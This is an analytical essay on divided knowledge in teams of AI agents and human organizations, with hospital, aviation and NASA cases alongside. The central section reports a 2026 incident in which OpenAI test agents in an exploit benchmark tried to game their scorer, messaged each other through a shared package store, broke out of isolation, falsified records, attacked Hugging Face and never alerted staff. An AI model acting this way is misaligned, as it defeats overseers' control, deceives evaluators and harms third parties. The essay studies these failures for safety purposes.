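In June 2025, two companies published advice on this question a day apart, and they appeared to disagree. Writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) recommended in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* using a single agent that sees everything. He imagined a lead agent that has to copy the game Flappy Bird. It asks one sub-agent for a background and another for a bird, and gets a Super Mario-style background and a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both sub-agents the full request would not be enough, because each would still make style choices the other can't see. For very long tasks, Yan suggested adding a second model to compress the history, though he admitted this was hard to get right.

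Anthropic's article defended parallel sub-agents. On the company's internal research test, a lead agent with sub-agents did 90.2 percent better than a single agent. For example, when asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the lead agent and its sub-agents divided the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

Dividing the work may not have caused the whole improvement, because the team may also have used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. According to Anthropic, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Still, a single agent can't always match a team by reading more, because its context window fills up.

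The two companies agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic said that most coding was a poor fit for its design because the parts depend on one another. Yan did not object to sub-agents that only answer questions and write no code. Finding out who sits on one company's board doesn't change who sits on another's, so sub-agents can do those searches separately. The two sub-agents in the shop example could not work separately, because one changed what counted as correct code for the other.

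The coding experiments of 2026 support Yan's position on tasks whose parts interact, but they don't test searches. Researchers would have to give one agent and a team the same number of tokens on both kinds of task to separate the benefit of dividing work from the benefit of using more tokens.

Using a single agent is also not always possible. Mediratta and colleagues point out that people on a large project send requests to their own agents without knowing about one another. Somebody would have to collect thousands of requests before one agent could see them all.

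By the following year Yan had partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that extra agents are useful as long as only one writes the code. His main example is an agent that reviews Devin's work. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. Cognition found that the review works best when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's history. These are the company's own figures, and Yan gives none for a reviewer that had the history.

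If he is right, a checker can benefit from knowing less. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question things the coding agent took for granted. The people who ran the pressure test at Macondo lacked this advantage because they already believed the cement was good. But the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, so the coding agent still has to decide which of the reviewer's objections matter.

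Cognition has had more trouble with agents that manage other agents. Yan says the managing agents assume that their sub-agents have the same information they do. Sub-agents also don't pass on discoveries meant for other sub-agents unless engineers take special steps to ensure it.

### Longer windows and shared files

Shared files let agents recover some of what is lost. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save their full work in files and send the lead agent only a reference, to avoid what it calls a "game of telephone". An agent can also store its old history and search it when necessary. *You don't need long context* (2026) concludes that agents can finish long tasks without keeping the whole history in their context windows. In the shop example, the second sub-agent could have found the temporary copies in the first one's code, but its instructions gave it no reason to look there.

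With a million-token window, the lead agent could take in everything its ten sub-agents had read without having to look for it, but models make worse decisions as the text in their windows grows, an effect known as context rot. Yan thinks this is one reason a reviewer does better with a short history. Khatua's agents also received their partners' messages automatically, in the text for their next step, and still often acted as if they had not received them.

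So an agent can also overlook information it has received. When a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent had both contradictory requests in its context window, it failed to satisfy them 38 percent of the time. That fell to 2 percent when it could run the tests and correct its work, because the tests showed where its code did not yet meet the requests. Mediratta and colleagues attribute the single agent's failures to limits in its ability, so inattention may explain only some of them.

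## What changes when hundreds of AI systems work at once

A developer checking whether the work of two coding agents fits together has one comparison to make. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, so 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three.

If a reviewer needed one minute for each comparison, she would spend about six working years comparing the agents' records in pairs and 2,400 comparing them in groups of three. Reading a sample wouldn't help much. If she read a random tenth of the records, she would have a 10 percent chance of seeing a fault that one record reveals, but only a 1 percent chance if the evidence was split between two records and 0.1 percent if it was split among three.

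She doesn't have to compare everything, because most pairs of agents change different files. Suppose each agent changes five files out of 10,000 at random. About 0.25 percent of pairs will share a file, so a program that sorts the changes by file would leave her about 1,800 pairs to examine. But sorting finds only the kinds of fault that somebody anticipated. In the online shop that charged customers old prices, the two sub-agents had changed different lines, and they could easily have worked in different files, in which case sorting by file would have missed the fault.

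An operator with many agents is also under pressure to ignore weak signs. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless records would raise about 300 false alarms for 30,000 agents. To reduce these to 10, the operator would have to make the monitor much less sensitive. It might then miss several slightly odd records that would be alarming together, as the pump company's four teams did.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

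In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they all got software from the same internal package store.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages in the package store. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

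These agents shared information much more readily than most of the groups in laboratory tests. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One likely reason is that they had a common aim, since a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped all of them. OpenAI also reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

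METR believes the group did things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have done. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only the others could use. But METR did not run single agents for comparison, and the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

### Faster than people can follow

Not counting files, the agents posted about 63,000 messages in five days, an average of one every seven seconds. A person who took ten seconds to read each message would have fallen behind even if they had read day and night.

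The attack also moved quickly. On 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. OpenAI says its agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's staff had a weekend to step in, compared with the years that outsiders had at NASA.

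### Copies of one model

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Copies can understand one another better than human specialists do, but outsiders can find their messages harder to follow. METR noticed that agents seemed to understand messages that were too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the agents writing and reading them were nearly identical and had similar tasks. The investigators needed a lot of context to interpret the same messages.

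Copies of an AI system may also share blind spots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar systems as a danger of large networks of agents. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain fault 20 percent of the time. Three reviewers who err independently would all miss it 0.8 percent of the time, but three copies with exactly the same blind spot would all miss it 20 percent of the time.

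The agents at OpenAI did share an important mistake. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. Much of the group's work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about or get around this check, which didn't exist. This doesn't prove that copies are especially prone to shared errors, because the agents had also read the same research paper and one another's messages, and people might have made the same mistake.

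OpenAI knew how it scored the test, and telling the agents would have corrected their mistake. Its staff had no reason to mention it, because they did not know that the agents were planning around a check that did not exist.

None of the agents tried to alert a person. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million. Their silence suggests that they shared a disposition or faced the same obstacle.

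Some agents reasoned that reporting the attack was not their task, and others saw no way to report it, though they did not look for one. Many recognized that the attack was outside what OpenAI had asked for. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but told nobody.

### Complete records and unreliable readers

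Investigators of human disasters often have to choose between conflicting memories, as the Rogers Commission did with Rockwell's warning about ice. METR had the agents' messages, their actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

But nobody could read all the records, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days.

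GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it made errors, often failed to pick out the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators could check only some of its work. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when they relied on analyses from the program they were meant to check. In the attack investigation, though, a shared budget was less of a worry than the risk that the model would interpret events as the agents did.

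The records were also incomplete. METR estimates that they covered slightly more than 90 percent of the activity on the message board. In about 7 percent of the records, agents had falsified some entries so that a command appeared to do something other than what it did. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR used AI readers to sort a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. About 60 percent seemed to want to learn how the scoring program worked, and about 30 percent seemed to want solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check this sorting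 carefully, so the disagreement remains open.

### Questioning an agent again, and the fear of blame

An operator can in principle question an agent long after the event, but METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. A fresh copy would not remember the attack and would have to infer the original's motives from the record, much as an outsider would.

Rerunning the situation with something changed is more useful, and nobody could do that with the pressure test at Macondo. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. OpenAI found that these break-ins could be more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the setting mattered a great deal, though OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

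Agents also have no career to protect. When some of the agents at OpenAI caused false alarms, they posted corrections for the others. Several accepted the likely failure of their own tasks because the result might help the group. A contractor's employee whose job depends on a customer may find it much harder to be so open.

Training can give an agent other reasons to hide things. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating during training, and that cheating became more common as training went on. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, always to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, but altering a record to fool a scorer is still concealment. The message board, however, was on OpenAI's system, where staff could have read it.

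### Who knew what at OpenAI

The agents had been sharing messages for two months before OpenAI's leaders understood that this mattered. The table is based on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw instances of both | Reports no action at the time |
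| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a test | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and the message board | Let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package store after taking control of it | Responders found the break-in, but leaders did not grasp the role of the message board | Rebuilt the store and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7–13 July | Set up new boards and attacked Hugging Face | Nobody had connected the agents with the attack | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
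| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests |

OpenAI says the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. This is close to Vaughan's definition of structural secrecy, because people lower down had seen the board but those responsible for oversight did not understand what it meant.

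OpenAI removed the shared password from new tests and blocked the route the agents had used to take control of the store. But the agents could still leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install software, and on 8 July they started doing so again. If leaders had known how much the agents relied on one another, they might have insisted on stopping the messages too.

The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence about the agents. OpenAI wrote the account, and a company has some reason to prefer a story in which its leaders lacked information. METR did not check it, because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of its investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the period officially began on 26 June, but nearly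 all the records it saw were from 7 July or later. The team's observation in May came before both dates.

### Missed warnings and a shared package store

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This explanation fits the decision of 27 June best. The on-call staff advised that the test could go on even though they knew that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen in May.

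The restart on 7 July is harder to classify. By then, somebody who put together all of OpenAI's records could have learned that:

- agents in separate runs had been exchanging messages since May;
- agents had reached the internet in May and used other people's Hugging Face credentials;
- agents had taken control of the package store in late June.

She would also have been somewhat reassured to see that OpenAI had rebuilt the store and reported the flaw to the store's maker, and that the signs of hacking came from a test of hacking, where they would look less strange. Even so, a competent reader would probably have wanted to block communication between the agents before starting again.

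But the responders already knew about the break-in, arguably the most alarming item on the list, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days after they found it. This suggests that poor judgment was at fault as well as divided knowledge. If the break-in did not lead to a longer pause, a note about a message board might not have either.

The test's design explains much of what happened, regardless of who knew what. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but OpenAI gave them a shared package store and, until July, a shared password. The store's software was not designed to stop its users from communicating. In July the agents reached the internet through a flaw that OpenAI had not known about, so sharing existing knowledge within the company would not have revealed it. A stricter barrier might have contained the agents even if nobody had noticed their messages.

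Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. At OpenAI, the agents interacted inside a test that was supposed to keep them apart. METR notes reports of message boards like the one at OpenAI in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### Half the evidence at each company

The clearest case of distributed knowledge came after the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. It knew which credentials the attacker had taken, but the records that identified the attacker were at OpenAI.

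The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. It had no reason to ask whether its agents were the attackers, because nobody at OpenAI had connected them with the breach.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the internet address of OpenAI's package store.

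An earlier exchange of evidence could not have prevented the attack, which had ended by 13 July, but it might have limited what followed. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. If the companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days sooner.

Slow disclosure explains little of this delay. Hugging Face announced the breach three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, a day after finding the link. But OpenAI did not publicly describe the agents' message board until a security conference on 5 August, more than two months after one of its teams first saw it. Until then, other companies running similar tests could not learn from what that team had seen, much as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon never heard about the near miss in the North Sea.

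## Measures that bring scattered knowledge together, and their costs

Nobody compared OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence about the July attack until a monitoring tool raised an alert. An organization can prepare for such cases by changing who receives evidence, how it is presented, or who is responsible for combining it. The pump company could send every seal specification to the service staff, print the highest safe temperature at the top of each one, or pay an engineer to look for mismatches between departments.

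### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand off their patients at every change of shift. I-PASS, a program for residents (doctors in training), gives each handoff a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of tasks, what might go wrong and what to do about it, and a restatement by the doctor taking over. This changes the form of the evidence by putting the seriousness first and preserving some of the outgoing doctor's doubts in the plans for what might go wrong.

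Starmer (2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, covering 10,740 admissions. Researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then counted again at the same time of year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing when it had happened.

| Incidents per 100 admissions | Before | After |
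|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that did not result from an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Total errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Harm that could not have been prevented hardly changed, as the researchers had expected. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

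The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Much of the improvement came from two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions. At the other seven, the rate fell 13 percent, from 17.3 to 15.1. Excluding those two after seeing the results is a harsh test, but it shows how much the average depends on them. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, yet errors fell significantly at only six. Errors in taking histories and examining patients dropped from 43 to zero, and better handoffs alone seem unlikely to explain so complete a drop.

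A later project took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. Landrigan (2024) reports in *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care* that the share of spoken handoffs that usually or always had all five parts rose from 21 to 64 percent. This time the residents estimated how many patients a bad handoff had harmed. Landrigan reports that harm fell by 42 percent. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports a 47 percent fall in major harm, from 1.7 to 0.9 events per resident per year, with a survey response rate of 58.6 percent. Residents who had just learned a better method might have been more likely to believe that their handoffs were safe.

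*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine elements of the handoffs were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. Other hospitals have found it hard to keep staff using I-PASS, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the method's most evident limitation. The evidence that I-PASS improves handoffs is much stronger than the evidence about how much harm it prevents.

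### Sharing estimates among clinicians

Under I-PASS, one doctor interprets what another has passed on. *Experimental evidence for structured information-sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and Aysola, 2023) tested whether clinicians judge better when they can see what others think. Across 84 trials, 2,941 clinicians read a case, estimated the patient's risk and chose a treatment. In the network groups, clinicians then had two chances to revise, each time after seeing the average estimate of four others. Clinicians in the control groups had the same chances to revise but saw nobody else's estimate.

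On a scale from 0 to 100, the accuracy of the estimates rose by 5.0 points in the networks and 2.5 points in the control groups, where clinicians worked alone. The share of clinicians who chose the right treatment rose by 7.3 percentage points in the networks and 4.3 in the control groups. The quarter who started out least accurate improved most, by 16.9 points in the networks and 8.7 in the control groups. The most accurate quarter lost about three points in both conditions. Centola and colleagues attribute the gain to accurate clinicians revising their estimates less, which pulled the others toward them.

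But everyone in the experiment had read the same case, so it shows that sharing judgments can correct individual mistakes, which is a different problem from divided knowledge. If the pump company's four teams had joined such a network, each would have seen that the others also put the chance of a fault at about 5 percent. None would have had a reason to revise its estimate, even though their combined findings implied a chance of 86 percent.

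### Confidential reports from pilots

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, invited pilots to report safety incidents, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Its analysts read the reports, call the reporter if they need more information, remove the names, and send alerts to people who can fix the hazard. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does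 not cover accidents or crimes.

The system gives reports from every airline to people whose job is to compare them. It has produced many warnings about particular hazards, such as misleading charts and confusing procedures, but its effect on accidents is much harder to determine. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and no controlled trial separates their effects. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that pilots have become more willing to report.

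NASA was running this system for the airlines while warnings about the O-rings stalled inside its own shuttle program. It set up a similar channel for its staff in 1987, the year after the Challenger accident.

### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organizations. They found that several people often watched the same task, and that junior staff could halt an operation.

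*The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) describes a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a wrench on deck. A jet engine could have sucked it in. The officer in charge sent about a dozen aircraft to land elsewhere, and hundreds of people searched until they found the wrench. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the seaman.

According to Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, people at Marshall and Kennedy expected a cancellation during the break in the final teleconference before Challenger's launch, and Marshall's top decision maker was listing whom to call to stop the launch. The engineers in Utah did not know they had this support. Vaughan advises fire crews to make it easier for subordinates and newcomers to speak up, though she expects this to remain hard in a crisis.

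The main objection to research on high-reliability organizations is that it studies successes. If organizations that fail also reward honesty and check work twice, those habits don't explain the difference. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental detonation or started a war by mistake. He found a history of close calls, and reasons for the people involved to play them down. A carrier crew also learns quickly which habits work because it launches aircraft many times a day, while NASA had fewer chances to learn, with only nine shuttle launches in 1985.

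Landau and Chisholm argue that organizations should be built around the search for error. In their view, managers who pursue efficiency remove the spare staff and duplicate checks that keep one failure from spreading. They want independent experts to look for faults in every plan, using engineering methods such as fault tree analysis, in which an analyst works backward from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it.

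At the pump company, she would start with "a seal fails at a customer's site". One possible cause is water too hot for the seal, so she would ask the purchasing staff for the seal's temperature limit and the service staff for the hottest water any customer uses. Her method would reveal the fault because it leads her to ask whether the water exceeds the limit, which neither department had a reason to ask. The method can't help with a failure that nobody thinks to put at the top of the tree.

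Landau and Chisholm concede that there is an optimal amount to spend on reliability, but think few organizations reach it. They cite an estimate that Challenger's loss cost $3.2 billion. Counting only money, a check costing $32 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a loss by one percentage point. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of a rare event, which makes the checks easy to cut. Overseers may also look for the wrong kind of error. For example, the day after the accident, the General Accounting Office canceled an investigation into why NASA was not launching fast enough.

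### When more reports hide the important one

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of evidence of a coming Japanese attack in 1941 but missed it because it was mixed in with many irrelevant or contradictory reports, which she called noise. The relevant signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand many of them fitted other explanations, such as sabotage or an attack elsewhere.

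More reports of a real danger can reassure people. For a time in 1985, O-ring erosion occurred on every flight. Vaughan found that the engineers had expected the stronger leak test to cause more erosion, so they took this as a sign that they understood the joint. A reporting system that only counted incidents would have given NASA more reports of erosion it already thought it could explain.

### Sharing too early

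A group can also settle on a wrong answer because its members share results too quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a computer model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

The old seal lasts a season in 50 percent of pumps. The new one lasts in either 60 or 40 percent, and nobody knows which. A depot fits the new seal only while it thinks 60 percent is more likely. Under Bayes' rule, each time a new seal fails, the odds that the new type is better fall to two-thirds (40/60) of their previous value. If the new type is better and three depots each try one, there is a 6.4 percent chance that all three fail.

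| Depot | Belief that the new seal is better, before the trials | After hearing all three results | After hearing only its own and its neighbors' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Middle | 58% | 29% | 29% |
| South | 75% | 47% | 57% |

If every depot hears every result, confidence in the new seal falls below 50 percent at all three, and they go back to the old one. Nobody tests the new seal again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the depots stand in a line and hear only from their neighbors, the south depot doesn't learn of the north's failure and keeps testing. Its later successes can lead the middle depot to try the new seal again, and the middle depot's results can then lead the north to do the same.

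In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups found the better option more often but took longer. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reported in 2017 that sparse connections make groups more accurate only when the problem is hard, for instance because the options are almost equally good or the samples are small. David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in 2007 with simulated agents that copy their neighbors' best solutions. Networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run.

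People may not behave like these agents. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for a good solution, and networks that spread information faster did better, even on a problem thought to favor slower ones. The models are a reason to keep some people testing alternatives, but a poor reason to withhold a known danger, since the depots' problem was that they stopped collecting evidence.

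### What separation protects

Some barriers exist because sharing information would do harm. In 1941 US codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials limited the copies to a few readers so that Japan would not find out its code had been broken. In one message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. Because of the secrecy, the commanders in Hawaii never received this clue.

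Privacy involves a similar tradeoff. NASA removes names from pilots' reports because many pilots would otherwise not write them, but once the names are gone, nobody can ask the pilots follow-up questions.

A check can also work better when the people doing it lack some information. In Starmer's study, the doctors who classified errors could do so fairly because they did not know which incidents came after the program began. The nurses who collected the incidents did know, which is a weakness of the study. Landau and Chisholm quote a Navy supervisor who said the chance of two attentive people making the same mistake at the same time approaches zero. That is true only if their mistakes are independent, which is less likely if they share their reasoning before checking.

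Separation can also be a safeguard, as it was meant to be for OpenAI's agents in July. Pooling knowledge makes a group better at whatever it is trying to do.

### Evaluators, audits and incident reports for AI

In September 2026, AI developers promised to let outsiders see more of their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

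California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report safety incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours.

| Measure | What someone could newly see | Status in early October 2026 |
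|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Warnings held by separate teams in one company, before an accident | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Independent audits | Whether a company's controls work as it says they do | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord |
| Incident reports to a state | The same fault at several companies | Required in California, and in New York from January |

None of these measures has a measured effect on AI accidents yet.

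An evaluator inside OpenAI could have compared the message board that one team saw in May with the break-in that another group found in July, but only with access to both teams' records and the job of comparing them. METR's investigators had neither, because their work covered little besides the attack. An evaluator also needs funding and authority independent of the project, as NASA's technical authority was meant to have.

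An auditor usually compares a company's conduct with its stated controls. An audit of OpenAI might have shown that agents in supposedly isolated tests could write to a shared package store, if the auditor had tested the isolation instead of reading a description of it. An annual audit would probably have come too late, since the attack came less than two months after the agents' first known messages.

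Incident reports could reveal a pattern that no single company can see, such as agents at several companies setting up message boards. But California's definition of an incident mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or clearly raise the risk of a catastrophe, so the board that OpenAI's team saw in May probably would not have qualified. United's near miss at Dulles would not have met that standard either. The laws also penalize companies that fail to report, while the aviation system protects individuals who report. An engineer who notices something odd still has to persuade her employer that it is an incident.

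Incident reports can also fail to cross national borders. On 25 September the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel lets one government warn the other, but the government giving the warning must first learn of the incident from its own companies.
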